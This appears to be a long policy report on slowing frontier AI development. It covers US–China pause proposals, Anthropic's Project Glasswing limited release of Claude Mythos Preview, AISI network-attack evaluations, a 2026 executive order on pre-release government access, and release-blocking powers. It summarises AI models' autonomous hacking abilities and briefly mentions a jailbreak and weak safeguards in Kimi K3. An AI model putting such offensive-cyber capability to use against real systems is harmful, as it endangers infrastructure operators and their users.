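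In Plan A, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project later decided that it might be better to start with domestic regulation. Lifland would use the early American pause he recommends to negotiate something like Plan A or the treaty. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down. A domestic cap on computing for research could provide some of the time needed for negotiations. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they would use to reach a lasting agreement.

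Fithian and Holliday study only a pause that the United States and China both want, provided each can verify the other's compliance. Holliday thinks a temporary American pause might encourage Chinese interest, but the ten-year plan does not depend on the United States stopping first. Lifland's order of action is riskier at the start but gives negotiators more time before the technology overtakes them.

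### The argument from competition

Those who want the United States to keep its lead make a serious argument that advanced AI may give the first country to have it enough military and economic power to stay ahead. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, China may take the lead. Washington cannot rely on a promise from Beijing, because a country that cheated successfully could gain enormously. They conclude that Americans should accept some additional risk of an accident, because it would be worse for an authoritarian government to control the strongest AI.

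Donald Trump rejects a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Amodei sees keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first as a reason not to pause, but he thinks companies can slow down as much as the American lead allows. He considers the more ambitious global agreements unlikely. The same reasoning shaped Anthropic's own rules. In 2023 the company promised to halt work that might be dangerous, but in 2026 it weakened the promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

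Beijing has also rejected calls to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is not a government position, but it gives some idea of how such calls look from China. It pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it raised the idea of a pause in June. China also has a strategic reason for suspicion, because if it has less AI hardware than OpenAI, stopping the production of training-capable chips now would preserve an American advantage. Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a larger share of the new chips or equal access to the research sites.

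*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, disputes that China would continue at its present speed. Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. They learn from the outputs of American models and from methods that American companies have already proved, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. The analysis concludes that limits on American companies' computing or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while delays in releasing finished models might leave it intact.

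American companies might also lose less ground than the size of a computing cut suggests. If frontier training runs normally grow fivefold a year, losing half its computing power would set a company back about five months in the size of the models it can train. But China could overtake the United States during a complete ten-year halt, even with nobody to copy. ChinaTalk's findings therefore support a modest unilateral slowdown by the United States, but not a unilateral hardwired pause.

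American policy has also not consistently followed the argument that a few months' lead in AI would decide the future. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export restrictions and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the argument would have strong reason not to let its rival buy the chips it needs to catch up.

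### Can rivals check each other?

Countries can agree to arms control without being friends. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. According to the article, American military protection did more than the treaty to keep allies from building their own. This is a good reason to doubt that signing a treaty would by itself restrain anyone. It is weaker evidence against a pause that both leading powers wanted, since India, Pakistan and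 Israel never joined the nuclear treaty and North Korea left it before its first test.

Another proposal, *AI breakout time*, borrows from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach the forbidden capability after it stopped complying. An agreement that keeps this time long gives the other side a chance to respond before the country gets there. *AI breakout time* attributes the Iran deal's collapse mainly to politics unrelated to this design. That may be true, but a government considering a ten-year AI pause would have to worry about the same kind of politics.

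The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* questions whether anyone can stop capabilities from spreading and recommends concentrating on controlling the most dangerous uses. This objection is strongest against an agreement that tries to take away existing knowledge. The hardwired pause leaves existing models in use and tries to prevent larger ones, which require chips as well as knowledge. The objection applies more strongly to the pause as training becomes more efficient and needs fewer chips.

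### Facts and values

Much of the dispute is about facts that nobody can yet establish: how quickly China would progress alone, how often inspectors would miss cheating, how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, and how each government would use powerful AI. Judging how bad it would be for the other side to win, compared with a catastrophe that kills everyone, depends partly on values.

A simple example with invented numbers separates the two. From the American point of view, a catastrophe is worth 0. Without one, an American lead is worth 1 and a Chinese lead is worth *L*. Suppose that in a race the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the United States has a 60% chance of finishing ahead if none happens. A verified pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5% and leaves the American chance of finishing ahead at 60%. If only the United States pauses, the chance of catastrophe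 is 15% and the American chance of finishing ahead falls to 30%.

- Race: 0.80 × (0.6 + 0.4*L*)
- Both pause: 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4*L*)
- Only the United States pauses: 0.85 × (0.3 + 0.7*L*)

A verified pause beats the race for any *L* between 0 and 1. Even someone who would hate a Chinese lead should prefer a verified pause, because it lowers the shared danger without changing who is ahead. A pause by the United States alone beats the race only if *L* is above 0.82, which means an American would have to consider a Chinese lead nearly as good as an American one.

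Now suppose *L* is 0.2 and China might cheat undetected, with the same result as if the United States had paused alone. The agreement is still better than racing if the chance of undetected cheating is below about 37%. Inspectors therefore don't have to be perfect, contrary to what opponents of a treaty sometimes imply. If a race were much less dangerous, with a 6% risk of catastrophe compared with 5% under a pause, and the other numbers were unchanged, the chance of undetected cheating would have to be below about 3%. People with the same values may therefore disagree about a treaty because they estimate the danger differently.

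The example counts only American preferences, although a catastrophe would kill people in countries that had no say in the race. It also leaves out the people who might die while a pause delayed new medicines. How much weight to give both groups is another question of values that better inspections cannot resolve.

### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The announcement did not limit training or give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

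In August, the think tank IFP recommended using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Neither task would commit either country to a pause. The two countries could start small, for example by jointly testing how well inspectors can count the chips in one data centre.

American politics may become more favourable to a pause. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The Democrats then won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan, but that it could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. Governments would then want a verified pause at once,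 which would be possible only if engineers had already built and tested the tools.

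## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing: defenders first

A single company can keep a finished model from the public without a treaty or new chips. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that this ability would soon spread, perhaps to developers who would not release it safely. Through the project, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could repair important software before the ability spread.

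### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model, which they could use to scan their own programs and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source developers.

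The partners were to share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they’re able". Anthropic promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned and any repaired flaws it could safely disclose. Its first progress report came out after 45 days.

On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and many makers of software that other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

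Anthropic wanted to release models of this class to everyone eventually, but it said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Such safeguards are hard to build because a defender who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may make the same request.

### The evidence for holding it back

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. It described three examples that maintainers had already fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an outsider crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In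 Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

Outsiders could check little else at the time. The security company VulnCheck searched public records in April and found 40 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one explicitly to Glasswing. This is weak evidence against the claim, since flaws awaiting repair stay out of public records. Anthropic published hashes for many of the secret flaws. These are digital fingerprints that will let others check later that Anthropic has not changed the details.

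There is better independent evidence of the model's skill at attacking networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 runs, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs. That version also completed 3 of 10 runs of a second simulation, which The Decoder describes as an industrial control system. The April version had failed the second simulation, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack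 controllers.

Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally good at the 32-step attack, chance alone would produce a gap this large in favour of the later version nearly one time in five. The second simulation adds evidence that the improvement is real.

These simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also starts inside the network, which is built to contain a route to full control. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, and could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. If an attacker had a 30% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would give an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, but only if staff did not lock the attacker out after the first failure.

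The simulation had no defenders, which makes it unrealistic for a large bank. A water utility with one technician may have nobody watching its network at night, so the result probably applies better to the utility than to JPMorganChase.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models continue a long trend rather than mark a sudden jump. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its trend for cyber tasks, in which the length of task a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Both may be right, because the Forum's example is a test of general programming. But if progress followed the trend, Anthropic's rivals were advancing too, and it could expect only a short head start.

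### From flaws found to repairs installed

Anthropic published its first progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), on 22 May. By then, according to the report, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, for which it publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals for reports and repairs in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November column comes from the dashboard's 2 November update (Anthropic, 2026), which covers flaws found by all Claude models.

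| Stage | Open-source software, 22 May | Open-source software, 2 November | Partners' own software, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 23,019 | 37,966 | More than 10,000 rated high or critical |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 of 1,752 reviewed (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | No total |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | No total |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 | No total |
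| Installed by users | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The first row counts possible flaws, most of which no person has checked. Six outside security firms do most of the checking. They reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports without this review, partly because some maintainers ask for them. By November, these made up 3,225 of the 5,087.

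Repairs have not sped up. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers repaired 532 flaws, or about 23 a week, and the pace slowed slightly after late August. Over the same period, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by 3,491, more than six times as many. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to repair the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported no more. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the reports are mistaken, some flaws are not worth repairing, and in May Anthropic thought it was missing repairs that maintainers had made without announcing them.

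According to the May report, a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, so individual repairs are often quick. The delay comes from the number of flaws and the shortage of people to deal with them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code are much faster because they do not have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to do the work. Anthropic's customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, a scanning tool built on a publicly available model.

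The backlog also makes it harder to keep to the usual disclosure deadline, which Anthropic's policy sets at 90 days. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws would still have been open in November, more than five months later, minus any that turned out to be duplicates or harmless. Anthropic must either publish the details of hundreds of unrepaired flaws or weaken the deadline.

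No figure exists for the last stage, getting released patches to users. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not have reached many of them. Patches arrive quickly when a web browser updates itself. By May, Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with the model's help, and most users would receive those repairs with little effort. Patches take much longer to reach users of wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but each device maker may still have to include the fix in its own updates.

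Outsiders have found problems with the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws about five months into the project. The dashboard then counted 421 repairs and the ledger 202. Some of the gap may be because the ledger was far from complete, with 2,736 entries compared with 7,349 in November. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. When the model examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one of the five flaws it reported was a real vulnerability.

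Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic's later corrections support some of the criticism. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic's total of reported flaws fell between October and November because the company had counted many duplicates. Its 94.2% confirmation rate also includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The number of repairs is a better measure of the project's value, and Anthropic also calls it more reliable.

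### How long the head start could last

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to outside developers on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs, as Mythos Preview had in April. Criminals would still have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use it, so its release did not end the defenders' advantage. But from then on the advantage depended partly on those safeguards, which Anthropic did not control.

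Such filters give no protection once an equally capable model is open-weight. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. For cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

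A four-month head start counted from 7 April ended on 7 August 2026, and a seven-month one ended on 7 November. Some partners had a few more weeks because they were using the model before the announcement. AISI cautions that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large step forward. Open-weight models will take longer to catch up if the next ones improve at their ordinary pace.

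Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, offers a partial check. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. AISI and its American counterpart reported in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 runs, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average it reached step 17, five steps short of Mythos Preview's average in April. It did much worse on a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. It never gained the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for about half of the flaws.

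So the head start began to run out in under four months for weakly defended networks, but it lasted longer for well-made software such as browsers. An attacker with a one-in-ten success rate would probably fail against one chosen target, but could expect to take over two of 20 networks like the simulated one. AISI estimated that a full run cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither model completed the attack.

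Repairs took longer than either estimate of the lag. By 2 November, five days before the seven-month mark, maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. An attacker with an equal model would still have to find the same flaws, but different people do find the same ones. Garrity counted 18 that someone else had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

Developers can renew the head start by giving defenders each new model first. A partner whose model is always four months ahead of the attackers' can keep finding flaws that attackers cannot yet find. This works well for a company that repairs its own software within weeks. An open-source project with a year's backlog of reports gains little, because by the time it gets to the latest reports, attackers can find those flaws too.

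### What happened when similar models spread

By August, four publicly available closed models had completed the 32-step attack, with the best two succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, though the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. The PaperCut attacker worked from a public patch at the end of that month and needed neither a zero-day nor a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Attackers may also have used stronger models to find undisclosed flaws, and some victims would not yet know they had been attacked. But the PaperCut case suggests that keeping the best model from attackers protects mainly those who install patches promptly. Glasswing could temporarily increase the danger to operators that don't, by adding to the patches that attackers can study.

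### Large companies before small utilities

None of the 11 named partners runs a power grid or a water system, and power and water suppliers did not join in significant numbers until eight weeks later. Anthropic responds that fixing shared software protects everyone who uses it. It estimates that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small town's water utility would never meet that standard, but the company that makes its pump controllers might.

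Giving the manufacturer access would probably help the utility more. The technician has no time to search the controllers' code for flaws and could not repair one without the manufacturer. The utility needs tested patches and someone to install them, and Glasswing doesn't directly provide either. Anthropic's most direct help for the people who make repairs was $4 million in donations, equal to 4% of the sum it offered for running the model. In June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repairs installed, where the November figures show help is needed.

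A private company also decided who would get this protection. Neither announcement explained how an organisation Anthropic had turned down could challenge the decision. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to such work. Governments could also choose the partners, a possibility that arose again with the US executive order of June 2026. But the independent body did not exist in April, and waiting for one would have used up much of the head start. That excuse is weaker now that Anthropic has run the project for months.

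### Leaks and commercial advantage

Two hundred organisations have access to Mythos Preview, and a criminal could use it by stealing a single employee's account. The partners reach the model through Anthropic or a cloud service and do not receive the weights, so Anthropic can close a misused account, but it cannot take back a stolen list of flaws. By November reviewers had confirmed 6,009 open-source flaws, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports through the firms that review them. Some of the rest are duplicates, but many are real flaws that their maintainers may not know about. A thief who obtained them would not need Mythos Preview. Faster reporting would leave fewer flaws undisclosed, but it would also give more work to maintainers who are already behind.

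Partners can secure their products before their competitors do, and several of them sell security services. Anthropic gained publicity and later a group of paying customers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. It also complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. The denial is hard to reconcile with the 271 flaws Mozilla found using Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. But that comparison comes from Anthropic's own report and does not include a rival's model.

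Anthropic also gave up general sales of its strongest model, while OpenAI began selling a comparable one within weeks. The commercial motive is therefore weak evidence that the restriction was unnecessary. It is a better reason to want independent counts of the flaws the partners found and fixed, because the only public figures come from Anthropic.

The partners had exclusive access for about six months. On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models, including the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions on cyber work. Smaller security teams can now apply.

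## The US executive order of June 2026: thirty days of early access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the federal government a part in choosing who gets early access to AI models. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners itself, and it expanded the project to about 200 organisations the same day. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models before other outsiders get them. It also tells federal agencies to help secure the systems those models could attack.

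### From submission to trusted partners

A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government, while a model is still under development, whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term, but it gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how good models are at cyber operations and to set the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model meets that level after consulting other officials.

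If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The result would look much like Project Glasswing after a month of government tests. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. The order also doesn't specify how long the partners have exclusive access or what happens if the tests go badly.

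Officials cannot use this procedure to refuse permission for a new model. According to the order, nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without the backing of an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

### Ninety days or thirty

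An early draft of the order would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft made it voluntary but gave the government 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the late May signing after inviting AI executives to attend. The version Trump signed was nearly identical to the later draft but gave the government 30 days instead of 90. Mondaq describes the shorter window as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

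David Sacks, the presidential adviser who criticised Amodei, argues that the 30 days need not delay a release. The order's text supports him, because 30 days is a maximum and can overlap with a company's own preparations. A developer that needs six weeks for its own tests would not be delayed by giving the NSA access during the first four, but one that planned to send the model to partners in ten days could face a delay of up to 20 days. The public may wait longer, since the order gives partners access before general release, though many developers would do that anyway.

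### A month of tests and a month of repairs

Testers can do a lot in 30 days because they can run one model against many simulated networks at the same time, and they need only reach a judgement about that model. Repairing infrastructure means changing thousands of programs and machines that belong to different people. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a patch, test it and install it. Forty-five days into Glasswing, maintainers had fixed about 6% of the open-source flaws reported to them, though some of the reports were only days old.

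The repairs may not have started when the order's 30 days end, because only the government and the developer have the model during that time. Software makers who could use it to search their own code get it afterwards, and only if the government and the developer choose them as partners. The 90-day draft would have given the NSA longer to study the model but made software makers wait longer for it.

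The government could tell software makers about any flaws it finds during its tests, giving them up to a month's extra warning. The order does not require this, and the NSA has a reason to keep some flaws secret, because it can use them for spying. A water utility would gain more from a long partner stage that included the maker of its pump controllers, but the order does not specify how long that stage lasts or who takes part.

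### Help for hospitals, banks and utilities

The other half of the order deals directly with repairs. Within 30 days, the military and the committee responsible for national security systems had to make cyber defence a priority. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had to issue binding directives to other agencies. CISA's directive encouraged those agencies to deal first with flaws that pose a demonstrable risk, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Private companies generally do not have to follow such directives.

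Under the order, CISA is supposed to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. They could also use covered frontier models where appropriate. The order's mention of small operators is welcome because Glasswing began with companies the size of Apple and JPMorganChase.

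However, the help may not amount to much. The order depends on money Congress has already provided. It told officials to look for grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools that find flaws, but a utility with one technician is unlikely to be one of those applicants. The order also expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists through US Tech Force, but that programme places people in federal agencies.

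Federal systems were still vulnerable almost six months later. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) lists several break-ins that came to light in November, including one at an unclassified system that American intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. The Treasury's financial crimes office was also investigating unauthorised access and had taken some systems offline. These incidents don't show that the order failed, since nobody knows how many attacks the new directives prevented.

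### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

To reduce duplicate reports of software flaws, the order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators within 30 days. Ten companies with similar models may scan the same program and send its volunteer maintainer ten reports of one flaw. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

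CISA and the Treasury launched Gold Eagle, the software for processing reports, in August. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. A report that meets CISA's requirements then opens a case in VINCE, the agency's existing platform for coordinating disclosure with software makers. Gold Eagle also sends details of confirmed flaws and their fixes to agencies and operators, starting with the most urgent. Participation is voluntary, and anyone who finds a flaw by traditional methods still reports it through VINCE.

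Luta Security, a vulnerability-disclosure company, thinks a clearinghouse like this could help, because maintainers are "drowning" in reports that AI produces much faster than people can check. Gold Eagle could take over some of the checking that Anthropic pays security firms to do, but maintainers would still have to write the patches. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has called for "ruthless prioritization", which is sensible but implies that many flaws will stay open.

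There is little evidence of results. The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no figures, and there appears to be no public count of the resulting repairs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the government had not named the participating companies, though Anthropic had said it would join. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. The Treasury's statements suggest an early focus on banks. Banks are better prepared than most water utilities, although an attack on the payment system would hurt everyone.

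Companies also need to know that a report will not be used against them in court. A 2015 law protects those that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Wiley Rein's lawyers advised companies to look for protection in Gold Eagle's contracts in case Congress let the law lapse.

### The unpublished framework

The framework for testing models was due on 1 August. An official said it was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not reveal its contents or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, staff went over it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. As of 13 October, the government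 had still not published it, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a company that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold. But publishing the criteria for trusted partners, or the procedure for challenging a decision, would not help anyone cheat. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, so companies have probably not stopped sharing models altogether.

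The earlier system was more open. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release since 2024, and it published information about what models could do. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, Gizmodo reported a directive restricting CAISI's work. The executive order has the NSA decide which models count as covered, based on a test whose details are secret.

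There appears to be no public record of any model going through the finished framework, and the government has not published a list of covered frontier models. It intervened in several releases before the framework was due. The table draws on Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

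| Model | What the government did | What happened to public access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June | Anthropic withdrew the models until it had strengthened their security |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with a limited preview, which began on 26 June | General release on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received the model before its release in July | No known delay |
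| Any model since 1 August | No public record | Unknown |

The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and within days of its launch nobody in the public had access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the department apparently acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak, and that it did so without a formal test or an agreed threshold. A working review might have caught the problem before customers began to depend on the model.

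The legal basis was also weak. Export controls restrict sending certain goods and information to foreigners. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a model's outputs do not exist until someone asks for them, and the department itself does not count potential access to information as a release. The government could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

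GPT-5.6 is a partial test of Sacks's argument. Sam Altman said OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June but limited access at the government's request, so the public got it 13 days late. The test is only partial because the framework did not exist yet, and a company that knew the rules a month ahead might have launched on time. Even so, the government was willing to delay a release less than four weeks after disclaiming any power to require approval.

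Two think tanks with very different politics concluded that the United States now effectively had a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement "de facto involuntary", and the Center for American Progress considers it voluntary "in name only". They may overstate how binding the system is, because OpenAI might have agreed to the request even without pressure. But the government had just taken a competitor's model off the market, so OpenAI's agreement is poor evidence that companies feel free to refuse.

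### The Accord, OpenAI's proposal and the European Commission

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The executive order concerns the weeks before a release, but these controls could also apply to a model that is never released, such as the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face. Like the order, the Accord is voluntary, and neither gives the government legal power to stop a release.

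OpenAI had asked for more than the order provides. Reuters reported on 9 September that it wanted mandatory national safety rules, and its position includes compulsory testing. Requiring every frontier developer to take part would solve the main problem with voluntary testing, which is that the most careless company can opt out. Compulsory testing need not give the government power to block a release. The law could require a company to hand over its model and publish the results, but let the company decide whether to release it. Amodei's legislative principles go further and would let the government stop a model.

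The European Union's executive, the European Commission, already has such a power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to restrict access to it in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The rules do not require approval before a launch, so a dangerous model could be on the market for some time before the Commission acted. A recall also would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

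### Should a government be able to block a release?

The case for a power to block releases starts with the fact that testing alone does not stop a developer from releasing a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though testers could not say whether it was safe. A developer that holds back a model after such a warning bears the cost, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on hospitals and utilities that had no part in the decision. If every developer has to meet the same standard, none loses customers to a rival that ignores its test results.

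Political misuse is the most serious objection. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a choke point created with good intentions will become a political tool for later administrations. The Center for American Progress gives the example that the government could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never find out. The government could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

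Unlike these hypothetical examples, the government's dispute with Anthropic is real. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk months before the export controls, and Anthropic sued. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been justified on security grounds. But without a published test, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to a dangerous model or punishing a company they disliked.

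This objection applies at least as much to the present arrangement as to a formal power. Officials have already removed one company's models and delayed another's, without a published standard or a deadline for a decision. A law could require written reasons, a quick decision and court review. If courts treat a model's outputs as protected speech, the US Constitution may require safeguards like these. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and perhaps a right for Congress to overturn them. Such rules would not stop a determined president from abusing the power, but judges and reporters would have something to check the decision against.

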